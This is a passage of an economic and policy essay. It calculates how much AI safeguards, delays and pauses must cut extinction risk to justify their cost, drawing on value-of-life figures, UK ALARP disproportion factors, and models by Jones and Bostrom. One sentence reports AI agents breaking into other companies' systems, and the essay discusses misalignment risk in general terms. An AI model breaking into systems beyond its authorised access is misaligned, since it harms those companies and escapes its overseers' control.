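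The same method works for catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters put the risk of such an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.73%, and cutting that risk by one hundredth is worth $8.4 billion to the United States. With the 2026 panel's probabilities, the same cut is worth about $11.5 billion if AI progress is slow and $58 billion if it is rapid.

A safeguard also cannot remove more risk than there is. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%. If they are right, no AI safeguard could lower that risk by the 0.1 percentage points that Shulman and Thornley assumed for their whole package.

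A commenter on the essay thought some measures could probably cut either kind of risk by 1% for less than $1 trillion. The commenter also recalled another reader's guess that $100 million could buy a 0.01% cut, which would put a 1% cut at $10 billion if the cost per point stayed constant. But the commenter had never seen a grant based on a full calculation of this kind.

### How much anyone could remove

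Jones assumed that spending could remove at most half of the risk from AI. The closest thing to evidence is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, and let them revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe if nobody added new safeguards, and again if organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

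For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the experts' estimate of the chance fell from 21.5% to 12%. It fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 16.6% to 7% for reckless competition between developers. For misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human ones, it fell from 17% to 9%. The experts therefore expected ordinary efforts to remove between two fifths and three fifths of each of these risks.

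That is close to Jones's half, but the events are much smaller than extinction. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, as a catastrophe. A 21.5% chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as a 1-in-39,000 chance of extinction. A safeguard that prevents an expensive cyberattack may also do nothing against a system able to kill everyone. The researchers described the efforts only briefly, so each expert may have had different safeguards in mind.

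The Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts the risk by 2100 at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. This difference doesn't show that slowing AI down removes four fifths of the risk, because progress might be slow because powerful AI is hard to build. That world is safer for a different reason than one in which developers could build a powerful system and choose to wait.

### One developer among several

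A single developer controls only part of the danger. Suppose four developers each have a 0.25% chance of causing extinction, for a total of about 1%. If one makes its systems perfectly safe, the total falls to about 0.75%. But if all four are about to build the same kind of uncontrollable system and one holds back, the risk may stay at 1%, because another will build it a few months later.

Frontier developers think they are close to the second situation. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of their employees signed in July 2026, says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Saeri and colleagues describe the same free-rider problem among developers that Leigh describes among countries. But rivals sometimes stop for their own reasons. After its AI agents broke into other companies' systems that month, OpenAI paused its model training, according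 to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A safeguard can also spread to rival developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that responsible practices help a company recruit, and that rivals adopt them when they hear why candidates turned them down. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and has an interest in believing this. If it is true, a developer's safeguard could remove more than that developer's own share of the risk. If three rivals, each posing the same risk as the developer, copied half of the safeguard, the total reduction in risk would be two and a half times what the developer achieved alone.

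### Six weeks before pretraining

The same essay announced a safeguard that can be used in the calculation. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei explains that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He adds that no incident prompted the delay, and that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

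*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works, gives a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The six-week delay has such a small effect largely because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime.

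Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research. That could cause a much longer delay. Gould and Bostock ran a 14-day wait through the AI Futures Project's model and found that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026).

Lifland's figure of two to three days covers only the time gained and leaves out any benefit from better security and alignment, which was the purpose of the delay. A reader of StanislavKrym's post raised the opposite doubt, asking whether Anthropic might just be between training runs. If so, the delay removed no risk, but Anthropic also gave up nothing.

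The reports on the delay don't give its cost, so the range used here, $100 million to $8 billion, is an assumption. The upper end is about six weeks of Anthropic's revenue, based on the $17 billion it took in during the third quarter (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) points out that current models stay on sale, so the true cost is probably much lower.

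Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that safety measures may affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). But the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. None of these figures includes lives lost because useful AI arrives later.

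The table shows the break-even risk reduction for three costs in that range, in chances per billion.

| Assumed cost | Everyone, US value | Everyone, income-adjusted (2024) | US residents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.85 | 3.2 | 20 |
| $1 billion | 8.5 | 32 | 204 |
| $8 billion | 68 | 256 | 1,630 |

To judge whether the delay reaches these thresholds, an analyst has to guess what a few days are worth. Suppose the total risk is 3%, as the tournament's experts thought, and an extra year of preparation would remove a tenth of it. Suppose also that the world gets only a quarter of the benefit because rivals carry on. A delay of two and a half days then lowers the risk by

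3% × 1/10 × 2.5/365 × 1/4 ≈ 5.1 in a million

or 5,100 in a billion, which passes every test in the table. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, and a year of preparation that removes only a hundredth of the risk, the fall is 65 in a billion. The delay then passes at a cost of $1 billion if everyone counts, fails at that cost if only Americans count, and fails at $8 billion in every column. Both sets of guesses are defensible, and they differ by a factor of nearly 80.

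### What a low threshold leaves open

A break-even figure can rule out a safeguard. If the delay cost $8 billion, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by 1.63 in a million to be worth it to Americans. The superforecasters put the whole risk of extinction from AI before 2030 at one in a million, so the delay would fail that test even if it removed all of that risk.

A low threshold is not evidence that the delay meets it. The threshold for a $1 billion delay is 8.5 in a billion, and it would be the same if Anthropic spent $1 billion on renaming its models.

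Critics of such calculations object that a tiny guessed probability, multiplied by a large enough stake, can justify anything. Here the stake is at most $118 quadrillion, so a guess below one in a billion justifies spending less than $118 million. The objection starts to apply when the claimed fall in risk is below about one in a million, because hardly any evidence could distinguish so small a fall from zero, yet it could still justify spending up to $118 billion. Eight of the nine thresholds in the table lie below this rough boundary, so a supporter of the delay should be able to defend an estimate well above the threshold.

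One way to do so is to divide the claim into steps that people can examine separately. For the security work, purely as an illustration, the steps might be a 1-in-20 chance that someone would otherwise steal the model's weights, a 1-in-10,000 chance that such a theft leads to extinction, and a 1-in-5 chance that the new security prevents it:

1/20 × 1/10,000 × 1/5 = 1 in a million

Security testers could gather evidence on how likely a theft is and how often the new defences would stop it. The chance that a theft leads to extinction would still be a guess, but critics would know which number to dispute.

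A safeguard may also increase the risk. Ilya Sutskever, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, warned that a badly implemented slowdown "can make things worse". RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, explained how this could happen if a careful developer stopped alone. In this example, AI has an 80% chance of going well if the careful developer builds it quickly, but only 60% if a rival does, so the risk doubles from 20% to 40%.

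Applying that ratio to the 3% estimate gives a risk of 3% if the careful developer leads and 6% if a rival does. Every 1-in-1,000 increase in the rival's chance of leading adds 30 in a million to the risk of extinction. On the more favourable guesses above, the delay lowers the risk by 5.1 in a million, so raising the rival's chance of leading by about 1 in 5,800 would cancel the benefit.

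## When the safeguard is delay: lives lost by waiting

A delay can also cause deaths directly. If an AI system would have helped researchers cure malaria in 2030, and a safeguard delays the system by a year, people die of malaria who would otherwise have lived. They belong to the present generation, so anyone who values safeguards by the lives of people now alive has to count their deaths too.

### The money value cancels

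A delay passes the test if

fall in extinction risk × number of people alive × value per life > lives lost by waiting × value per life

The value per life appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

break-even risk reduction = lives lost by waiting ÷ number of people alive

If 10 million people die because of a delay, the delay has to lower extinction risk by 10 million ÷ 8.3 billion, or about 0.12 percentage points, to break even. If a year's delay holds back a technology that would have prevented all of that year's roughly 60 million deaths, it has to lower the risk by about 0.7 points. The fivefold gap between American and British values per life would affect these figures only if an analyst used different values for different people, such as lower ones in the poor countries where most malaria deaths occur.

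These thresholds are far higher than those for safeguards that cost only money. At the US value per life, a $1 billion safeguard breaks even if it lowers extinction risk by 8.5 in a billion, while a delay that loses 10 million lives must lower it by 0.12 percentage points, or 1.2 million in a billion. Those 10 million lives are worth $142 trillion at the same value, more than the world produces in a year.

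The tournament's superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. If they were right, no delay can lower the risk by 0.7 points, and a delay that loses 10 million lives has to remove about a third of the risk to break even. If the experts' figure of 3% is right, the delay that needs a 0.7-point reduction has to remove about a quarter of the risk, and the one that loses 10 million lives has to remove about a twenty-fifth. If a year of preparation removes a tenth of that 3%, as in the more favourable guess about Anthropic's pretraining delay, it saves an expected 25 million lives. A year's delay would then lose more lives than it saved if AI would have prevented more than about two fifths of all deaths in that year.

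### Counting years again

Extinction kills people of every age, but most people who die in an ordinary year are old. Suppose 10 million people die during a delay, and each would otherwise have lived another ten years. The delay loses 100 million of the 297 billion life-years that everyone alive has left. To save as many expected life-years as it loses, it must lower extinction risk by about 0.03 percentage points. If the 10 million are small children with 70 years ahead of them, the threshold is 0.24 points.

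The result also depends on how much AI might lengthen life. The table is for a one-year delay that causes 60 million deaths. It assumes that the people who die would otherwise have had ten more years at today's life expectancy, and that everyone who avoids extinction eventually gets the longer life.

| Effect of AI on lifespans | Years lost by each person who dies waiting | Years lost by each person in an extinction | Break-even cut in risk |
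|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents the deaths, but lifespans stay normal | 10 | 35.8 | 0.20 points |
| Adds 20 years to every life | 30 | 55.8 | 0.39 points |
| Gives everyone 1,400 years | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0.72 points |

If a cure for ageing would make lives very long, a person's present age hardly matters. An 80-year-old who dies just before the cure loses about as much as a child who does, so the threshold is again the one we get by counting lives.

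### Jones on growth and longer lives

Before he modelled safety spending, Jones asked whether to use a dangerous AI at all, in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He had set out the model in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In its simplest form, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use brings a 1% risk of extinction. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth

growth rate ÷ annual extinction risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10 years of consumption

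A year of life is now worth about six years of consumption to an American, and its value rises as people get richer. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, which Growiec and Prettner call θ. If θ is 1, people must become 55 times richer before a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, which takes 40 years and brings a total extinction risk of about one in three. If θ is 2, they need to become only 57% richer, so they stop running the AI after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the threshold falls from ten years of consumption to five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so they should never switch the AI on.

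In a second version, the whole risk comes at the start and AI may also cut the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting.

| θ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When θ is 2, even infinite consumption would raise the first limit only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because satisfaction has a ceiling. Halving the death rate would raise it to 29%. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Both change people's chance of dying, so the gain from lower mortality doesn't shrink as people get richer.

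Most of that 29% comes from the lower death rate with AI. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year in addition to the death rate, so later years lose weight at 2% a year without AI and at 1.5% with it. Leaving growth aside, the acceptable risk is 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. Without the extra discounting, it would be 50%. Jones's planner also counts people born later, but a planner who counted only people now alive and discounted at 1% would reach the same limits.

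Jones compares using AI with never using it, and says that waiting may be better if it lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added a six-month pause that cut the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of the cases Houlden tried, the pause did more harm than good because it postponed growth. The exceptions all had low curvature and either a low discount rate or the larger cut in risk.

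### Bostrom's risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes longer life central to the question of when to build superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die of something if nobody cures ageing. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

Bostrom takes the person-affecting view and assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if

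(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. If success would raise the 40 years only to 60, the limit is 33%.

The acceptable risk differs from person to person. If AI would add 20 years to every life, someone with five years left gains life expectancy at any risk below 80%, but someone with 60 years left gains only if the risk is below 25%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

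Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where a reader objected that the same calculation would justify killing 96% of people for certain to give the other 4% 1,400 years each. Bostrom answered that the calculation shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also notes in the paper that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and some of his later models allow for this. Another reader, cousin_it, pointed out that the models leave out the possibility that people survive in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death.

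### How long to wait

The 97% limit applies only if the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom next supposes that superintelligence is ready today and that each year of safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. The table shows the wait that gives people now alive the longest life expectancy.

| Share of risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 95% starting risk |
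|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom prints 14.3 years in place of 31.4, an error that a LessWrong reader found by rerunning his formula.)

Long delays make sense when the starting risk is high and safety progress is moderate or slow. There is no point in waiting if safety work achieves little, and the wait is short if progress is very fast. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens many of the waits because it gives less weight to the distant centuries of a long life. At that discount rate, it is best never to launch if the starting risk is 50% or more and there is no safety progress.

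Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built the system, because they can then study it directly. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, at 25% for another year, at 5% for five years and at 2% after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it fully. But each of these pauses ends when one of the assumed phases ends, so their lengths depend largely on a schedule that nobody has tested.

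### Too many deaths in the first year

The waits Bostrom calculates are also short because his model has too many people dying at the beginning. To get an average of 40 years of remaining life, he gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which makes 208 million deaths in the first year. By his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, the real number is about 62 million, or 0.75% of people. Most people die late in life, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than his constant death rate implies.

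In his basic model, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(death rate before AI − death rate after) ÷ (death rate before AI + rate of safety progress)

If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the threshold is 19% with Bostrom's death rate and 6% with the real one. For a starting risk of 20%, using the real rate raises the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. For a starting risk of 5%, it is still best not to wait, since a year's work removes only half a percentage point.

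### What a delay would really cost

All these results assume that successful AI would save nearly everyone from ordinary causes of death. If it instead had a one-in-four chance of preventing half of all deaths, a year's delay would lose 7.75 million lives on average, and would break even if it cut extinction risk by 0.09 percentage points. The results also depend on how many people have access to the treatments. A LessWrong reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived to 1,400. Average remaining life across the world's population would then rise by about four hours.

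Bostrom accepts that new treatments need long clinical trials and more time to reach the whole world. That lag doesn't by itself reduce the number of lives lost by delaying AI. If cures arrive ten years after the AI that finds them, delaying the AI by a year still delays the cures by a year. Fewer lives are lost if trials or hospitals are the bottleneck, or if medicine would find the same cures without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that an anti-ageing breakthrough from another source could justify a much longer wait, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is.

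Many safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from theft or monitoring a system already in use, do not postpone any cure. These safeguards only have to meet the much lower thresholds for money costs. Even a pause can avoid delaying medical advances if it covers only the most general and autonomous systems. One LessWrong reader argued that more limited AI could deliver many of the benefits people expect from superintelligence.

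If AI is delayed by a year, the people who die that year miss the cures it would bring and everyone else gets them a year late, whereas after extinction nobody gets them. This favours waiting, provided the delay ends. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, or push the work to less careful developers. On his assumption of 1,400-year lives, a 1% chance that a pause becomes permanent adds almost a percentage point to the cut in risk needed to justify it, which is more than the year's deaths add. For someone who expects AI to add only 20 years to a life, the same chance adds about a third of a point.

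Bostrom's calculation also leaves out future people by assumption, and he says he won't argue that this view is correct. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. But giving weight to the future doesn't always favour caution. In one of Jones's cases with infinite consumption and half the death rate, a lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. In that model, births continue at the same rate while deaths fall, so success leads to a much larger population.

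Jan Kulveit objected on LessWrong that a count of life-years also leaves out what living people want for their children and for the world after them. Bostrom replied that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. Another reader calculated how a little concern for later generations would change the wait, using Bostrom's death rate, a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year. If people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations, the wait would rise from eight months to eleven years, and they could still expect to live another 1,008 years.

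## Whether the sum supports a large disproportion factor

Many safeguards delay no cures and cost only money. For these, the British test could require a developer to spend at most the benefit multiplied by the disproportion factor. Because the benefit covers 8.3 billion people, it can justify very large spending even if the factor is 1. The claim that the factor should be large is a further one, because it means developers must pay many times what the safeguard is worth. The two claims are easy to confuse, since both seem to follow from the possibility that everyone might die.

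### Counting the deaths twice

HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis let the factor rise with the severity of a major accident. In an example from UKOPA's 2004 checklist, a chemical plant has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 240. Removing that chance over the plant's 25-year life is worth £8,200 at the values of the time. The checklist multiplies this by 10 because the consequences of such explosions are high, so the company might have to spend £82,000.

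But the £8,200 already includes the consequences, and the 20 deaths account for £6,250 of it. At another plant, the likely accident would kill one person and is twenty times as probable. Expected deaths are the same, so preventing them is also worth £6,250. If an inspector uses a factor of 2 for the smaller accident and 10 for the explosion, the limits on spending are £12,500 and £62,500. That allows up to £2.5 million per death prevented at one plant and £12.5 million at the other. The inspector is valuing the prevention of a death five times as highly when many people would die together, without having to justify the difference.

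It is hard to say where such a premium should stop for extinction. If the factor started at 1 for a single death and rose tenfold with every thousandfold increase in deaths, it would reach about 2,000 for extinction. Factors used in official practice are far lower. The checklist calls a factor above 10 unlikely, and Rushton (2006), an HSE inspector, told pipeline operators in a talk titled *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis* that the factor is "rarely" more than about 30.

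*Edwards* doesn't require the double count either. When a court weighs risk against sacrifice, a larger risk outweighs a larger sacrifice even if the disproportion factor stays the same. The court may have meant only this when it said that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows.

Part of the official approach avoids double counting. In instructions it has since withdrawn, HSE tied the factor to individual risk (the danger to the most exposed person) and societal risk (which depends on how many people an accident could kill). It suggested a factor of 1 or 2 for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 for risks at the limit of what is tolerable. The benefit includes the fall in risk but not the level it falls from, so a factor that rises with individual risk adds something the benefit leaves out. But a factor that rises with the number of people who could die counts those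 lives twice, because the benefit already includes them.

### A £1 billion safeguard

Suppose an AI safeguard costs £1 billion. The table shows how much the safeguard must reduce extinction risk, at HSE's value per life, before a developer has to adopt it.

| Whose lives count | Factor of 1 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | 1 in 19 million | 1 in 190 million | 1 in 560 million |
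| UK residents only | 1 in 157,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 4.7 million |

Raising the factor from 1 to 10 makes the threshold ten times lower, while counting everyone in the world instead of only UK residents makes it 120 times lower. A developer who counts everyone and uses a factor of 1 therefore faces a stricter test than one who counts only UK residents and uses a factor of 30. A campaigner for safeguards would gain more by establishing that people outside the UK count than by winning the case for a larger factor.

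British guidance doesn't settle whether they do. The 1974 Act protects employees and, as ONR summarises it, "everyone else", but regulators wrote their advice with a plant's neighbours in mind. Uncertainty about what the safeguard achieves matters about as much as either choice. The two sets of guesses about Anthropic's six-week delay differed by a factor of nearly 80.

### When no cost could be disproportionate

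If the available safeguards together lowered extinction risk by a full percentage point, the benefit at HSE's value would be £188 trillion, or about 2.1 years of world output. A disproportion factor of 10 would raise the spending limit to 21 years of output. But multiplying HSE's value by the expected number of lives saved overstates the value of so large a cut in risk. For a person with the world's average income and one year's output to spend, Hammitt's formula gives a value of 87% of that output, and a factor of 10 still raises the limit to nearly nine years of output.

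No company or country could spend such sums. A factor of 1 already requires every safeguard that exists, so raising it to 10 makes no difference. If the system would still be dangerous with all of them in place, the remaining choice is whether to build it.

British regulators have a separate standard for that choice. ONR notes that an operator can do everything reasonably practicable and still leave an unacceptable risk, and that cost-benefit analysis can't justify an intolerable one. According to Rushton's slides, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year "cannot be justified save in extraordinary circumstances". A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable.

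An extinction risk of 1% over ten years exposes everyone to a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the British limit of 1 in 10,000. If the tournament experts' 3% by 2100 is spread evenly over the period, it comes to about 1 in 2,600 a year, which is also over the limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is under it. These forecasts cover all AI, but the British limit applies to a single site or activity. If four developers shared the experts' risk equally, each would be almost exactly at the limit.

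Treating that as a pass would be odd, because the limit protects individuals who live near a hazard, and they are usually few. If one company exposed everyone on Earth to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year, it would cause an average of 830,000 deaths a year.

### Losses the developer leaves out

A safeguard may seem to need a large disproportion factor only because someone has left out most of its benefit. HSE estimates that a fatal workplace accident costs society £2,264,000, of which the employer bears only £111,200. An employer that counts only its own losses will think that a £2,264,000 measure to prevent one death costs about 20 times what it is worth, even though the measure breaks even for society.

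The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose the £1 billion safeguard lowers the chance of an ordinary accident, such as a cyberattack that would cost £10 billion, by one percentage point. It also lowers extinction risk by 1 in 10 million. A developer who values only the ordinary accident gets

£10 billion × 1% = £100 million

so the cost is ten times the benefit, and only a factor of 10 would require the safeguard. Adding the lives of everyone alive changes this to

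£100 million + £18.8 quadrillion ÷ 10 million = £1.98 billion

The safeguard now passes with a factor of 1. If only UK residents count, the extinction term falls to £16 million and the cost is again nearly nine times the benefit. A developer who had already counted everyone and then applied a factor of 10 "for catastrophic risks" would be correcting for an omission they had already fixed.

### Reasons for a factor above 1

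A disproportion factor above 1 is easier to defend if it corrects for something missing from the estimated benefit, usually uncertainty. Suppose a regulator thinks the £1 billion safeguard is equally likely to lower extinction risk by 1 in 10 million, 1 in 100 million or 1 in a billion. The middle estimate is 1 in 100 million, but the average is about 1 in 27 million. A developer who used the middle estimate would understate the expected benefit by a factor of about 3.7, and a disproportion factor of that size would correct the error. If the developer had already used the average, applying the factor would count the uncertainty twice.

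The checklist treats uncertainty separately from the disproportion factor. It warns that inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more, and that exceeding the limit by less than this is not a compelling reason to refuse a measure. With a disproportion factor of 10 and inputs that uncertain, an employer would have to show that the cost was about 30 times the benefit to make a convincing case for refusing.

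A better argument for a factor is that it could correct for developers underestimating the benefit. The developer usually knows the most about its system, but it saves money if the estimated benefit is low. If developers typically reported a third of the true benefit, a factor of 3 would offset the underestimate. An independent estimate would address the problem more directly, but regulators may not have one.

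Aversion to mass death supports only a very small disproportion factor. The British rail surveys found premiums of at most 18% for large accidents, which would justify a factor of about 1.2, and those accidents were tiny compared with extinction.

The lack of consent is a stronger reason for a large factor. A miner accepts some danger in return for wages, but almost nobody has agreed to be put at risk by an AI developer. People in one British study wanted about six times as much money to accept a road injury as they would pay to avoid it. HSE's value is based on what people would pay, so a factor of 5 for imposed risk is at least arguable. It would raise that value to about $14.7 million per life, which is close to the American figure, so anyone who applies a factor of 5 to the American figure may be counting the lack of consent twice.

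Locke's disproportion factors don't follow consent consistently. At low risk, they can be higher for workers than for the public, although workers have agreed to more risk. If people have a right to refuse a risk, a developer doesn't get their permission by buying more safeguards.

### Permanent disempowerment

The largest harm without an official price may be permanent disempowerment, in which people lose control over the future and the capacities they need to shape it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this separately from extinction, which ends human life. The paper expresses the expected loss as the probability of the event times the average loss if it happens, but notes that this equation doesn't supply a value for humanity's future.

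The VSL doesn't supply one either. It is a price for avoiding death, and people might live through disempowerment in good health, perhaps even in comfort. An analyst who wants to include the harm needs a number, k, for how bad disempowerment would be for a person now alive, as a fraction of how bad death would be. Adding disempowerment to the benefit then has the same effect as multiplying the extinction benefit by

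1 + k × (fall in disempowerment risk ÷ fall in extinction risk)

Suppose a safeguard lowers the risk of disempowerment four times as much as it lowers the risk of extinction. The multiplier is then 2 if k is a quarter, and 5 if disempowerment is as bad as death (k = 1). With k at a quarter, a multiplier of 10 would require the safeguard to lower the risk of disempowerment 36 times as much as the risk of extinction. For someone who thinks permanent servitude would be worse than death, k is above 1.

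Official values include no estimate of k, but researchers could try to estimate it with the risk-risk method from the Newcastle Study. Someone who is indifferent between removing a four-in-a-million chance of disempowerment and a one-in-a-million chance of death has a k of a quarter. The answers would depend heavily on how the interviewer described disempowerment, since nobody has experienced it and it could take many forms.

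Counting the harm in the benefit is better than hiding it in the disproportion factor, because critics can then dispute k directly. There is a precedent in HSE's checklist, which doubled the value of preventing a death from cancer instead of raising the factor for carcinogens.

Analysts also need to check what their probabilities cover. The 5% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers covers both extinction and disempowerment. Multiplying it by the number of people alive and the VSL already treats disempowerment as equal to death, so a further factor for disempowerment would count it again. Counting only people now alive also leaves out most of those who would suffer from a permanent loss of control, because they have not been born.

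### Other uses for the money

One argument against a large factor is that the money could save more lives elsewhere. At the threshold for a factor of 10, the £1 billion safeguard prevents 44 deaths on average, at £22.6 million each. Safety measures that just break even at HSE's value would prevent 442 deaths for the same money. A rule that moved £1 billion from those measures to the safeguard would therefore lead to about 400 more deaths.

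The strength of this objection depends on where the money comes from. It is strong if a health ministry pays or if a laboratory takes engineers away from better safety work, but weak if the developer would otherwise have spent the money on advertising or paid it to shareholders.

Rushton's slides include a case from the oil industry. BP once used a rule, published in 1994, that counted safety measures as worthwhile below $1 million per life saved and not worthwhile above $10 million except in extraordinary circumstances. Valves to shut off undersea pipelines had a calculated cost of £80 million per life saved, about 62 times the £1.3 million that Rushton gives as the value of preventing a death in 2006, so even a disproportion factor of 30 would not have required them.

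Britain's nuclear industry has had a similar argument about caution. The British Safety Council writes that the industry has pushed the ALARP principle "to its limit" because the consequences of failure seem so severe. It warns that over-engineering creates secondary risks, and cites control-room research showing that operators of very safe systems concentrate on paperwork and lose touch with the plant. The UK government complains that regulators use a public radiation target of 0.02 millisieverts, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 a year from all sources, and says this leads to costly upgrades with no health benefit. Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), by Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex, replies that the deregulation drive rests on assumption and plays down the safety risks.

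HSE is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001, and the government has fallen behind on the nuclear reforms that are to include a definition of "grossly disproportionate". Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* at the end of September that some clarifications, including on definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late.

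Uncertainty can also count against a large factor, because a factor can't compensate for not knowing whether a safeguard helps. If the £1 billion safeguard is as likely to raise extinction risk by 1 in 50 million as to lower it by that much, its expected benefit is zero, and remains zero when multiplied by a factor of ten.

The legal test has another gap when the safeguard is a delay. UKOPA's checklist counts only the company's own costs. If a delay holds back a cure, the company's lost profit counts as part of the sacrifice, but the deaths of patients waiting for it may not. HSE does offset risks that a measure transfers to other people, but only to the extent that the company controls them, and it is unclear whether a missing cure qualifies. If the test leaves out the patients' deaths, a factor of 10 could require a delay that kills more people than it saves. The UK government plans to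 let ONR weigh climate, national security and growth, which suggests that the government sees a similar problem in nuclear power.

### Whether a poor developer can refuse

The test applies whether or not a developer can afford the measure, though ONR accepts that difficulty in finding the means to carry it out can sometimes count as part of the "time" or "trouble" involved. A start-up that can't afford a reasonably practicable £1 billion safeguard would generally have to give up the activity that needs it.

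Lost profit counts, so a developer with a profitable product can claim a larger sacrifice. The checklist limits this by separating lost production from deferred production. If oil stays in the ground while engineers work on a platform, the company can sell it later, so it can count little more than the interest on the delayed income. Under that rule, a six-week delay to $8 billion of AI revenue would cost only about $32 million at 3.5% a year. An AI developer would answer that its models go out of date, so much of the revenue would be lost for good. The true cost probably lies between $32 million and $8 billion.

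British practice is to charge whoever creates the risk. HSE (2026) even recovers the cost of its inspections from the companies it regulates. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a charity that campaigns on AI risk, proposes a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove a defect. All the developers in the chain would be jointly liable, and those who release a model's weights would remain responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Such liability should make developers more careful about disasters that leave victims to sue and a company able to pay, but it adds little against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or pay.

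Charging developers makes sense for safeguards on their own systems, since the customers and shareholders who benefit from the risk then bear its cost. Research that any developer could use is closer to a public good, so governments have more reason to fund it. The two payers may face different tests. Suppose the £1 billion safeguard lowers extinction risk by 1 in 50 million, a benefit of £376 million. A treasury using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but a regulator using a factor of 3 would require a developer to buy it. That difference is defensible if the factor exists because the developer imposes the risk on others, but harder to defend if the factor only corrects for uncertainty, which is the same for both.

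### The test in AI law and company frameworks

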